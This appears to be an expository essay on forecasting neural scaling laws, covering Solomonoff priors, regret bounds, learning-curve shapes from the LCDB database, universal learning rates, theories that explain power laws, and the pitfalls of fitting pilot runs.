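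In the three-day breakfast example, suppose the two constant histories, TTT and NNN, have probability 1/4 each because they are easy to describe, and the other six have probability 1/12 each. (These numbers are invented, since the true complexities of such short strings depend almost entirely on the programming language.) The method that starts with T and then repeats the previous day's result is wrong on 39% of days on average, and the method that predicts the opposite of the previous day's result is wrong on 61%. Under the uniform prior, both were wrong on half the days on average.

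Wolpert replies that this work assumes a particular prior and then finds differences between algorithms under that prior, which the no-free-lunch theorems allow. He makes a similar complaint about another defence of Occam's razor, which compares broad models instead of single hypotheses. He says the same reasoning can make any algorithm look better than any other if one redefines the models. He once derived a form of the razor from the weaker premise that an algorithm does better on average as it receives more data, but he regards that premise as an assumption too.

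Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives a simplicity prior from a uniform one. A universal computer runs random bits as its program, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Random bits are much more likely to spell out a given short program than a given long one, so simple outputs are more probable. M is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Hutter holds that running the uniform distribution through a computer defeats the negative conclusions of the no-free-lunch theorems. It does avoid them mathematically, but Wolpert's answer still seems right, because a uniform distribution over programs is a different assumption from a uniform distribution over outputs, and someone has to choose between them.

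Changing the computer can also change the probability of any given sequence by any factor, according to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026). Hutter acknowledges that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator program, and suggests putting all our scientific knowledge before the data as extra input. A series of five pilot runs is a very short sequence, so in practice the prediction would depend almost entirely on the background knowledge.

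Sterkenburg also points out that every computable prediction method corresponds to some measure of description length, and so favours what is simple by that measure. Someone who expects scaling to break at 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore also appeal to simplicity, by choosing a language in which such a break has a short description. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which bias a method has, and which data that bias suits, than to look for a universal bias.

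### Late breaks in a regular curve

Suppose the forecaster accepts the Solomonoff prior anyway, and the data really do follow some computable rule. Hutter gives a strong guarantee for this case. If the prior gives the true sequence a weight w, then

Σ (1 − probability given to the correct next value) ≤ ln(1/w)

where the sum runs over the whole infinite future. For a rule that takes 20 bits to write down, w is 2⁻²⁰ and the sum is below 14. The reason is that the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities for its individual steps, and this product can never fall below w, because the true rule alone contributes that much. Too many bad predictions would push it lower.

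Hutter notes that this bound gives no guarantee about the next observation after a fixed number n. He therefore looked at a run of n identical observations, all ones, and worked out the probability that a zero comes next. Up to a constant factor, it is

M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n))

For every program that prints ones forever, there is a variant that prints ones up to step n and then a zero. Specifying n takes about K(n) extra bits, so the variant's weight is about 2^(−K(n)) times that of the original. Observing ones through step n does not change this ratio, because both programs predict them all.

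For most n, K(n) is at least log₂ n, so the probability of a break at the next step is at most about 1/n. The exceptions are numbers with short descriptions, such as 2²⁰, where the prior makes a break more probable than at a typical number of similar size. Hutter finds this odd but not completely absurd, and mentions the software problems that people expected on 1 January 2000. For training compute, it looks more like an artefact of the units. The prior would make a break at exactly 10²⁴ FLOP more probable than one at 3.7 × 10²⁴, though there is no obvious reason for a network's performance to change at powers of ten.

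Nobody can compute K(n), but a simple substitute shows how the risk adds up. Give probability one half to a curve that never breaks, and spread the other half over possible break points in proportion to 1/(n · (log₂ n)²), which is roughly the smallest value that Hutter's formula allows. After a million regular observations:

- the chance of a break at the very next one is about one in 400 million;
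- the chance of a break before the curve is ten times as long is about one in 200;
- the chance of a break at any later point is about one in 30.

Even after a trillion regular observations, the last figure falls only to about one in 60. After just ten, the chance of a break before the curve is ten times as long is about one in twelve. These figures also depend heavily on the forecaster's initial probability of one half that the curve never breaks. If that probability had been one tenth, the one in 30 would be nearly one in four.

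A simplicity prior gives high confidence in the next step but much less in the next order of magnitude, which is how far scaling forecasts usually have to extrapolate. It is also unclear what n, the number of observations, should be. A training curve may have 250,000 recorded steps, while a scaling curve may have a dozen runs, and recording the loss twice as often doubles n without adding any information about larger scales.

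The total error stays bounded even if the curve breaks once and then follows another simple rule, because the whole curve still has a short description, consisting of the old rule, the new rule and the break point. A break after a billion observations takes only about ten more bits to describe than one after a million, so the bound hardly depends on when the break comes. A forecaster using the Solomonoff prior would make a large error at the break, then learn the new rule and do well again, but the recovery would not much help a company that had just paid for the training run at the break.

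Hutter also gives a bound on future errors alone, which depends on how much information about the rule is missing from the past observations. In his example, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors allows up to a million errors, but after the first picture the bound on future errors allows only a handful. This bound helps when past observations contain the information the forecaster needs. If nothing in the earlier data indicates a break, the bits needed to describe the break still add to the bound.

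Nobody can run this forecaster exactly, because the Solomonoff prior is not computable. Sterkenburg uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why no computable substitute can match it. For any computable forecasting method, a computer can generate a sequence by always choosing a next value to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The method never learns to predict this sequence, so every practical approximation fails on some computable pattern.

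### A learner with the best possible exponent

Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, uses a similar search over programs to construct a learner with a guaranteed learning curve. Given n examples and a time limit, it lists the first log n possible programs and runs each one as a learning algorithm on 99% of the examples. It then tests the results on the remaining 1% and keeps the best. If any algorithm within the time limit has expected error G(n) on a problem, the universal learner's error G*(n) satisfies, for large enough n,

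G*(n) ≤ G(0.99n) + 15 · √(log log n / n)

The last term is about 0.024 at a million examples. If the best algorithm's error falls as n^(−α) with α below 1/2, the universal learner's error eventually falls with the same exponent and almost the same constant. The guarantee also covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that for any fixed number of examples, there is a problem on which the learner does badly. Nakkiran instead fixes the problem and lets the number of examples grow. The limitation, as he says, is that the result requires "large enough n". The universal learner reaches the k-th program only when n exceeds e^k. With a trillion examples it would try 27 or 28 programs, none longer than four bits. To reach the first ten-bit program it would need more than 10⁴⁴⁰ examples. Goldblum and colleagues mention a good image-recognition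 model whose code fits into 280 characters, which is very short for such a program but still around 2,000 bits.

Below that size, the guarantee provides no information about the learner's performance, and Nakkiran presents his learner as a demonstration of the pitfalls of purely asymptotic analysis. A forecaster can know that a learner has the best possible exponent in the limit without knowing the exponent's value or the size at which the power law begins. The guarantee is also relative to other algorithms, so the universal learner does badly on a problem where no algorithm does well.

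### Track records and regret

Cross-validation can reliably choose among a huge number of candidates, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 examples. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the winner's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error, though the formula they print gives 2.4. This guarantee doesn't cover forecasts of larger training runs, because those runs don't come from the same source as the runs already measured.

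Schurz's meta-induction applies induction to forecasting methods, giving more weight to those that have done well so far, and does not need the condition. Sterkenburg compares this type of argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. The mathematics of meta-induction comes from the study of prediction with expert advice.

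In the version that Sterkenburg gives, each method states a probability for every possible next outcome. If it gave probability p to what then happens, it loses −ln p. The meta-inductive forecaster starts with a weight wᵢ for each method i and predicts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies every method's weight by the probability that the method gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The regret relative to method i is the forecaster's total loss minus that method's total loss. On every possible sequence of outcomes,

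regret relative to method i ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)

With m methods and equal starting weights, the right-hand side is ln m for every method. The forecaster's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum of the methods' probabilities, so it is at least wᵢ times that of method i. Taking logarithms gives the bound, which does not grow with the number of forecasts, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. Hutter's bound uses the same inequality, with starting weights set by a simplicity prior.

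Suppose two methods predict whether each new model will land on a fitted scaling curve. The trend-follower always gives a probability of 90%, the doubter always gives 50%, and both start with a weight of one half. If the first ten models land on the curve, the cumulative log loss is 1.05 for the trend-follower, 6.93 for the doubter and 1.74 for the meta-inductive forecaster. The forecaster's regret relative to the trend-follower is 0.69, just within the limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The trend-follower now has 99.7% of the weight, so the combined forecast for the eleventh model is 89.9%.

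If the eleventh model misses the curve, the combined forecast will have given that outcome a probability of only 10%. The guarantee still holds, because the trend-follower did slightly worse than the combined forecast on that model and is still ahead of the doubter overall. If the misses continue, the doubter's weight exceeds the trend-follower's only after the fourth in a row.

The current weights also limit future regret. After the ten successes, the meta-inductive forecaster can lose at most another 0.003 relative to the trend-follower, whatever happens next. Relative to the doubter, the limit is 5.9, about the loss from assigning a 0.3% probability to an event that then happens. A good track record therefore makes the guarantee tight relative to the method that has been winning but loose relative to the one that would do better if the trend breaks.

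In Wolpert's example of Professors Smith and Jones, betting on the past winner and betting on the past loser do equally well on average across all possible universes, even if the loser has only ever searched at random. This is compatible with the regret bound, which holds in every universe but guarantees only performance close to that of the available methods. When all universes are weighted equally, as in Wolpert's average, no method beats guessing, so matching the available methods gives little advantage.

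A relative guarantee does not make a particular forecast accurate, whether or not one accepts the even average. If every method in the pool extends the same power law past a break, the combination extends it too. The guarantee may also take too many forecasts to become useful. With a thousand equally weighted methods, the bound allows a regret of 6.9, about the loss from answering 50% to ten yes-or-no questions. After ten such forecasts of large training runs, the combination could therefore trail a perfect method by nearly as much as someone who had ignored all the evidence.

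A track record can also support more than one rule. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 point that someone has to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past, and that induction cannot justify the choice. Ten successful extrapolations of a loss curve fit the rule that power laws break just beyond the largest run so far as well as they fit the rule that power laws continue. Unless the forecaster knows something about how networks learn that makes a break at that point unlikely, the only reason to prefer the second rule is that it takes a few bits less to state, because it has no cut-off.

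## Assumptions about the shape of the curve

Forecasters who doubt that a power law will continue can assume something weaker, for example that extra data never makes a system worse. A weaker assumption is less likely to be wrong than a specific formula, but it rules out fewer outcomes.

### Curves that never rise

A learning curve is monotone if error never rises as the training set grows. An invented example shows what this assumption supports by itself. Error has ten possible levels, from 0 to 9, the last measured level is 4, and three larger scales remain. With no assumption the curve could continue in 1,000 ways, but if it must be monotone, only 35 are possible. The next level is 4 in 15 of those, 3 in 10, 2 in 6, 1 in 3 and 0 in 1. A forecaster who considers all 35 equally likely should therefore give a 43% probability to no improvement at the next scale.

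These counts are the same whether the measured levels were 9, 7, 5 and 4 or 4, 4, 4 and 4. Monotonicity only requires each value to be no higher than the one before it, so once the forecaster knows the last value, the earlier ones don't restrict the future. A forecaster who assumes only monotonicity therefore can't take rapid progress so far as a reason to expect more.

The 43% also depends on how many remaining scales the forecaster counts, which is an arbitrary choice. If m scales remain, the probability that the next level is still 4 is m/(m + 4). Counting six scales instead of three raises it to 60%, even if nobody will ever train a system at the last three. Monotonicity alone implies only that the next level will be at most 4. The probabilities come from assuming that all monotone curves are equally likely, which is hardly more natural than assuming that all curves are equally likely.

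More data does not always help either, even on average over many training sets. In their 1996 textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi call a learning method "smart" if its expected error never rises on any problem as training data is added. They conjectured that no smart method could also approach the best achievable error on every problem. Vladimir Pestov later disproved this by constructing one, but most methods in everyday use are not guaranteed to be smart.

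### Diminishing returns

A curve is convex if each additional example helps no more than the one before, so the latest drop limits every later one. In the invented example, if the level before 4 was 6, the next drop can be at most 2, which leaves 8 of the 35 continuations. The next level is 2 in four of them, 3 in three and 4 in one. If the level before was 5, four continuations remain. If it was already 4, only one remains, in which the curve stays at 4. Convexity is a strong assumption because a single flat step rules out all later improvement.

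In the earlier example of five pilot runs, the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.13, to 2.49. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by no more than the previous one did, the sixth run's loss must lie between 2.36 and 2.49. That leaves 14 of the 200 possible values, compared with 50 under monotonicity alone. It also rules out the 2.26 that the power law without a floor predicted.

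But this result depends on measuring returns per tenfold increase in compute. If returns diminish per unit of compute instead, the limit is much weaker. The sixth run adds ten times as much compute as the fifth did, so its loss could fall by ten times as much, to 1.19. Learning theorists usually mean this weaker kind of convexity, and the stronger kind does not hold for some very good learners. For example, an error of 0.3 · e^(−n/10⁹) after n examples has diminishing returns per example. But the error is 0.297 at ten million examples, 0.271 at a hundred million, 0.110 at a billion and almost zero at ten billion, so on a logarithmic axis the curve looks nearly flat and then drops steeply.

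### How often real learning curves are well behaved

In 2022 Felix Mohr and colleagues published LCDB 1.0, a database of learning curves, and concluded that the large majority were monotone, convex and free of peaks. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that conclusion premature. The older database had too few training-set sizes to show narrow peaks, and its analysis compared only neighbouring sizes, so it could miss a slow rise.

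LCDB 1.1 covers 28 learning methods and 265 classification datasets, all tabular. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% per step, compared with 41% in the older database. Each point on a curve averages 25 repeats with different splits of the data. The main analysis uses 72 datasets that other researchers had selected partly to exclude very easy problems.

To test whether a curve is monotone, Yan and colleagues find the pair of training-set sizes with the largest rise in error from the smaller to the larger. They use a paired t-test to compare the 25 repeats at those two sizes. Because they picked the most suspicious pair, they divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs (a Bonferroni correction). A curve from 16 to 2,048 examples has 57 sizes and 1,596 pairs, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below about 0.00003. For convexity, they check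 triples of sizes to see whether the middle point lies above the straight line between the outer two. The same curve has 29,260 triples, so the threshold is even stricter. They count a curve as well behaved unless it clearly fails.

Without feature scaling, 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone and 10.3% were significantly non-convex. Yan and colleagues call the 14.3% that failed at least one test ill-behaved. On LCDB 1.0, 8.1% of curves failed at least one of the same tests. Each test could wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves, so noise could cause up to 10% to fail at least one. The real false alarm rate is probably much lower, because the Bonferroni correction is very cautious.

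Yan and colleagues distinguish three ill-behaved shapes:

- Peaking: error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Another name for this is sample-wise double descent.
- Dipping: error falls at first, then rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data.
- Phase transition: error drops abruptly after a stretch of slow progress.

In the data, 4.4% of curves peaked and 7.1% dipped. A finite curve can't show that error never recovers, so the test for dipping only checks whether error was significantly higher with the largest training set than with some smaller one. Some of the dips could be peaks if the curves were longer. Yan and colleagues identified the phase transitions by eye and don't report how common they are.

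The rates differ enormously between learning methods. These are for the 72 datasets with unscaled features:

| Learning method | Ill-behaved | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 65.3% | 2.8% | 56.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 29.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 20.8% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
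| Logistic regression | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sigmoid machine failed on 58.1% of all 265 datasets, the perceptron on 27.9% and gradient boosting on 1.9%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of methods. Yan and colleagues write that they dropped quadratic discriminant analysis because some of its curves were not reproducible, but the rates they list for each method average 14.3% only if it is included, and 12.6% otherwise.

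Some of the causes are known. Linear discriminant analysis has to invert a matrix that it estimates from the data. When there are about as many examples as features, which is roughly where the peaks occur, that matrix is close to having no inverse, so inverting it greatly magnifies small errors. Most of the perceptron's peaks occur because the software trains on batches of fixed size. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. Standardising the features removed these peaks and cut the perceptron's rate on the 72 datasets from 29.2% to 6.9%, but it only reduced the rate across all methods to 11.2%. Other cases remain unexplained. Ensembles of decision trees have very regular curves almost everywhere, yet they dip severely on a dataset of endgames from the board game dou shou qi.

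Ill-behaved curves are also harder to fit. Yan and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law with four adjustable numbers, a − b(d + n)^(−c). The squared error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones. The same was true of non-convex curves compared with convex ones. A worse fit is expected, because a falling power law can't follow a curve that goes back up. They measured the errors on the same points they had fitted, so the comparison does not show how much worse the extrapolations would be. However, they cite earlier comparisons in which formulas fitted to the start of each curve often chose the best method no more reliably than picking whichever had the lowest error so far. This is similar to the monotone counting example, where only the last value mattered.

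It is unclear how far these percentages apply to large neural networks. The datasets are small, most of the methods are classical, and Yan and colleagues used default settings. Language-model studies use far more data, but they measure only a few sizes, so they could easily miss a narrow peak. A forecaster could be fairly comfortable assuming monotonicity for gradient boosting, but the database gives no reason to assume it for a method without a record of its own.

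### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

Monotonicity and convexity limit the next point but don't determine how fast the curve falls in the long run. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out which long-run rates learning theory can guarantee. In their setting, the learner knows a class of candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, and some rule in the class is perfect or as close to perfect as one likes. Classical theory takes the worst possible problem separately at each number of examples, so its bound is the upper edge of a whole family of curves, and no single problem need follow it. Bousquet and colleagues instead follow the curve of each problem by itself. A class is learnable at rate R if some learning method satisfies

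expected error after n examples ≤ C · R(c · n)

for every problem, where the positive constants C and c may differ from problem to problem.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that for any class with at least three rules, the best guaranteed rate is either exponential (e^(−n)) or linear (1/n), or else learning can be arbitrarily slow and no rate can be guaranteed for all the class's problems.

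Any class with finitely many rules can be learned at an exponential rate. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of cases fits n random examples without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the examples soon rule out imperfect rules. The class of thresholds, which answer yes to every real number above some cut-off, is learned at a linear rate, because the uncertainty about the cut-off is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. Learning the class of all possible rules can be arbitrarily slow.

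The constants make it impossible to tell from measurements which rate applies. Error can never exceed one, so a large enough C makes the inequality true over any starting stretch, however long. All three rates are therefore compatible with the first billion points of any curve. Suppose there are a thousand candidate rules and the best of the imperfect ones errs on one case in a million. The bound on the probability that an imperfect rule remains a candidate is then 1000 · (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is above one, and so uninformative, until n exceeds about 6.9 million. Someone who doesn't know that error rate can't know when the exponential fall will begin. With the error of 0.3 · e^(−n/10⁹) from above, someone with ten million examples would see a curve that looks almost flat near 0.3, even though it is falling towards zero.

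The exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured match neither the exponential nor the linear rate, but they don't contradict Bousquet and colleagues' proof. "Arbitrarily slow" describes the guarantee for a whole class, and a particular problem in that class can still have a power-law curve with any exponent. The networks may not have reached their final regime, or may not have been the best possible learners. The proof also requires a perfect rule, which real text and speech don't have.

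The rate depends on the learning method as well as the problem. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies methods that pick any rule consistent with all the examples. These methods have four possible rates, adding log(n)/n to the three possible for the best methods. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the best method learns exponentially fast, but picking an arbitrary consistent rule guarantees only 1/n. For some other classes, the best method is also exponentially fast, but a badly chosen consistent rule can be arbitrarily slow. Even the best methods are limited on some classes. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi) covers several classes of rules with k parameters, including a class of neural networks, and shows that for any learning method there is a fixed problem on which its expected error exceeds a constant times k/n at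 infinitely many values of n.

*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) extends the analysis to squared error without assuming that any candidate is perfect. With a finite list of M candidates, the gap to the best candidate falls exponentially with the number of examples n on each fixed problem, while the best guarantee that covers all problems at once is proportional to log(M)/n. One method achieves both, but no method can when the list is infinite. In that case, a better guarantee about the eventual rate means a worse guarantee at any particular number of examples, which is the kind a forecaster usually needs.

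### Slow learning and the location of the floor

Devroye and colleagues give a stronger negative result, which holds for any sequence of positive numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and shrinks towards zero, however slowly. For every learning method, there is a single problem on which its expected error never falls below that sequence, even though a perfect rule for the problem exists. For example, the expected error on such a problem could still be at least 1/32 after 10¹⁰⁰ examples.

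In the proof, the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own frequency. A coin flip fixes each number's label in advance. After n examples, the learner has the labels of the numbers it has seen and can only guess the rest. Its expected error, averaged over the possible labellings, is therefore at least half the combined frequency of the unseen numbers. If the frequencies have a long enough tail of rare numbers, that total shrinks arbitrarily slowly as n grows.

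A simpler version uses K equally frequent numbers, and the average error is at least ½ · (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With ten billion numbers and a hundred million examples, this bound is 0.495, barely better than guessing. Devroye and colleagues add that the theorems still apply under some conditions that seem reassuring, such as inputs spread evenly over an interval and label probabilities that vary smoothly. They also point out that one can't tell from training data whether such conditions hold.

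*Statistical Learning Theory* splits a learner's excess error into two parts. Estimation error is the gap between the rule the learner picks and the best rule in its set, and it shrinks with more independent examples at a rate that holds for every source of data. Approximation error is the gap between the best rule in the set and the best possible rule, and it can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the set grows. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the data term B/D^β roughly corresponds to estimation error and the model-size term A/N^α to approximation error. Learning theory therefore offers less support for assuming a particular rate of improvement from bigger models than from more data.

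The floor of a scaling curve is also hard to estimate. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that without further conditions, no estimate of the best achievable error on a yes-or-no problem has a guaranteed rate of convergence. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, proved the same for squared error. For any estimator and any sequence that shrinks to zero, there is a problem on which the expected estimation error is at least as large as the sequence's corresponding term at infinitely many sample sizes.

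A simplified example shows why. Suppose each input is drawn from a trillion equally likely numbers. In one world, a coin flip fixes each number's label in advance, so the best achievable error is 0. In another, a new coin flip decides the label each time a number comes up, so the best achievable error is 0.5. The data can distinguish the two worlds only if some number comes up twice, and with 100,000 examples the chance of that is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, any estimate of the best achievable error is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds.

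If a learner would eventually reach the best achievable error, that error is the floor of its curve. Any procedure that estimates the floor from the early part of the curve then also estimates the best achievable error, so the theorems apply to it. A forecaster can fit a floor with a narrow margin of error, but that margin depends on the formula being right beyond the data. If a learner levels off above the best achievable error, its floor depends partly on the learner, and the theorems don't cover it directly.

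Estimation becomes possible again if the correct answer can't change too sharply between similar inputs. Neighbouring inputs then have nearly the same correct answer, so most of the difference between their recorded answers is noise. Half the average squared difference across such pairs estimates the best achievable squared error. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues proved that with n examples and d ≥ 5 input features, this estimate is off on average by at most a constant times n^(−2/d). Halving this bound takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, which is about a thousand times for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ times for 100. The constant depends on how sharply the correct answer can change, which the forecaster also has to assume.

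### Where a power law could come from

A power law is a much stronger assumption than monotonicity or convexity, because a few parameters determine the whole curve. Several theories derive a power law from properties of the data, which would give forecasters a better reason to trust it than its good fit so far.

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) uses a model very similar to the one in Devroye and colleagues' proof. Each input has a fixed label, and the learner memorises what it has seen and fails on everything else. If input i has frequency pᵢ, the learner's expected error after n examples is

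Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

because it fails on an input only if none of the n examples contained it. The frequencies alone determine the shape of this curve. With finitely many inputs, error eventually falls exponentially, and if each input is half as common as the one before, it falls roughly as 1/n. Hutter's main case is a generalised Zipf's law, where pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Linguists know the pattern from word frequencies, in which a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Error then falls as a power law with exponent α/(1 + α). To produce the range of exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured, the frequencies would have to fall as i^(−1.08) at one end and i^(−1.54) at the other.

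Such a power law can end without warning. Suppose the frequencies are proportional to 1/i², but there are only a million inputs. Up to ten billion examples, the error stays within 10% of a power law with exponent 1/2. At ten trillion examples, it is about a two-thousandth of what that power law predicts, because the learner has seen almost every input. A forecaster extrapolating the power law would have missed this improvement. If there were a second, much larger group of rare inputs, the curve could instead flatten.

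Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), start from the geometry of the data. Real images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so one can think of them as lying on a curved surface of some lower dimension d. With D training examples on that surface, the distance from a new case to its nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network copies the answer of the nearest example and the true answer varies smoothly, its error is proportional to that distance, and its squared error falls as D^(−2/d). If it also gets the local slope right, its error is proportional to the distance squared, and its squared error falls as D^(−4/d). In that second case, exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 imply dimensions from about 57 down to 11.

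This theory assumes that the surface has the same dimension and smoothness at every level of detail, whereas Hutter's assumes a power law in the data. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional from a distance but a three-dimensional tangle of fibres close up. For data like that, the D^(−4/d) formula gives an exponent of 2 while the examples are far apart and 4/3 once they are close enough to resolve the fibres, so measurements on small datasets would show only the exponent of 2. Bahri and colleagues also describe a regime in which either the data or the model is already so large that it hardly limits performance. Increasing it further then shrinks the remaining gap in proportion to 1/D for data, or to one over the network's width for the model, whatever the dimension.

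In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each quantum lowers the loss only on the cases that need it, and networks learn the most frequently needed ones first. If these frequencies follow a generalised Zipf's law, and a network has learned the first k quanta, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to k^(−α). Many sudden improvements then add up to a smooth curve. The paper demonstrates this on an artificial task of many small puzzles with Zipf-distributed frequencies. The network masters each puzzle abruptly, while its average loss follows a power law.

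Unlike a fitted curve, the quantum theory links two exponents that researchers can measure separately. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data is α/(1 + α), which is always smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, so the data exponent was smaller, as predicted, and not far from the predicted 0.25. But Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, so the data exponent was larger. Either the theory or one of the fits may be wrong, so these results are weak evidence for or against the theory.

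All these theories predict power laws over the range already measured, so measurements in that range are little help in deciding which theory is right. A forecaster can check the properties of the data that the theories depend on, such as how often different patterns occur or how many dimensions the data have, but only about as far as the curve has been measured. In Hutter's model, the improvement from the next tenfold increase in data comes mostly from inputs so rare that the existing data contain few or no examples of them. To predict that improvement, the forecaster has to assume that the frequencies of these rare inputs continue the pattern of the common ones.

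## Fitting a scaling law and extending it to larger models

Forecasters have to get a scaling law's constants from measurements, whichever theory of power laws is right. They train a set of pilot runs, tune each one, choose a formula, fit it to the losses and use it to predict the loss at a larger scale. A mistake at any of these steps can make the forecast wrong even when the formula fits the pilot runs well. This happened with both of the best-known scaling laws for language models.

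### Choosing and tuning the pilot runs

A few pilot runs at very different scales are more useful than many at similar scales. The uncertainty in the slope of a straight line fitted on log-log axes shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but in direct proportion to their spread. Covering four orders of magnitude instead of two therefore helps as much as quadrupling the number of runs. Small runs also use very little compute. If training data grows in step with model size, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

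But small models are harder to tune. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With four hyperparameter configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. The law was accurate only with 256. Good settings become more common as models grow. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

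According to Lourie and colleagues, the expected gap between the best of M random configurations and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the gap takes four times as many configurations if γ is four, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is one, the value it approached in their larger models.

Poor tuning also biases the forecast, because it raises the losses of small models more than those of large ones and so makes the fitted curve too steep. Suppose the smallest pilot's loss is 3% too high, the largest pilot's loss is exactly right, and the two are three orders of magnitude apart in compute. A straight log-log line through both points will be about 3% too low at three orders of magnitude beyond the largest pilot.

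The forecast also assumes that the developer will tune the large run as well as it tuned the pilots. Nobody can afford to try 256 configurations at full size, so developers either set up the network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows, or fit additional scaling laws to predict the best settings. Larger models tolerate a wider range of settings, which makes both approaches easier.

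### Fitting the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants in their formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, by comparing the logarithms of each run's measured and predicted loss. The difference between the two logarithms is roughly the percentage error. They penalized these errors with a Huber loss, which grows with the square of errors below about 0.1% but only in proportion to larger ones, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit.

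An optimisation program then adjusts the five constants until it can't lower the total penalty further. It can get stuck at a poor solution, so researchers start it from many different points and keep the best result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used a grid of 4,500 starting points when they repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

### How errors grow with distance

Two invented curves show how much the choice of formula can matter even when both fit the pilot runs about equally well. One has a floor and the other doesn't:

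- 1 + 2C^(−0.10)
- 3C^(−0.0586)

Here C is compute as a multiple of the smallest pilot run's. Both curves start at a loss of 3.00 and nearly meet again at C = 1,000, where both are close to 2.00. In between, they never differ by more than 0.035. At C = 1 million, the curve with a floor is at 1.50 and the other is at 1.34. At C = 1 billion, they are at 1.25 and 0.89, a gap of 0.36. The curve with a floor needs about 110 times as much compute as the other to reach a loss of 1.3.

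The curves agree at small scale because one lacks a floor but has a smaller exponent, and these two differences cancel. If the curve with a floor is correct and someone fits the other one, the missing floor lowers the forecast at a million by 0.50 and the smaller exponent raises it by 0.33, so the forecast is 0.17 too low. At a billion, the missing floor lowers it by 0.75 and the smaller exponent raises it by only 0.39, so it is 0.36 too low.

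To see why the floor dominates further out, suppose the fitted curve gives the correct loss at the largest pilot run, where the reducible loss is R. The forecast is for k times as much compute. If only the exponent is wrong, by a small amount δ, the forecast is off by approximately

R · k^(−α) · δ · ln k

and if only the floor is wrong, by an amount e, it is off by

e · (1 − k^(−α)).

The exponent error grows with the logarithm of the distance at first. But it affects only the reducible loss, which itself shrinks towards zero, so the resulting error in the forecast eventually shrinks too. The floor error keeps growing until the forecast is off by the full amount e. For the curve with a floor, starting from C = 1,000, the errors are:

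| Compute relative to largest pilot | Exponent too large by 0.01 | Floor too high by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 times | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| 1 million times | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| 1 billion times | 0.024 | 0.087 |

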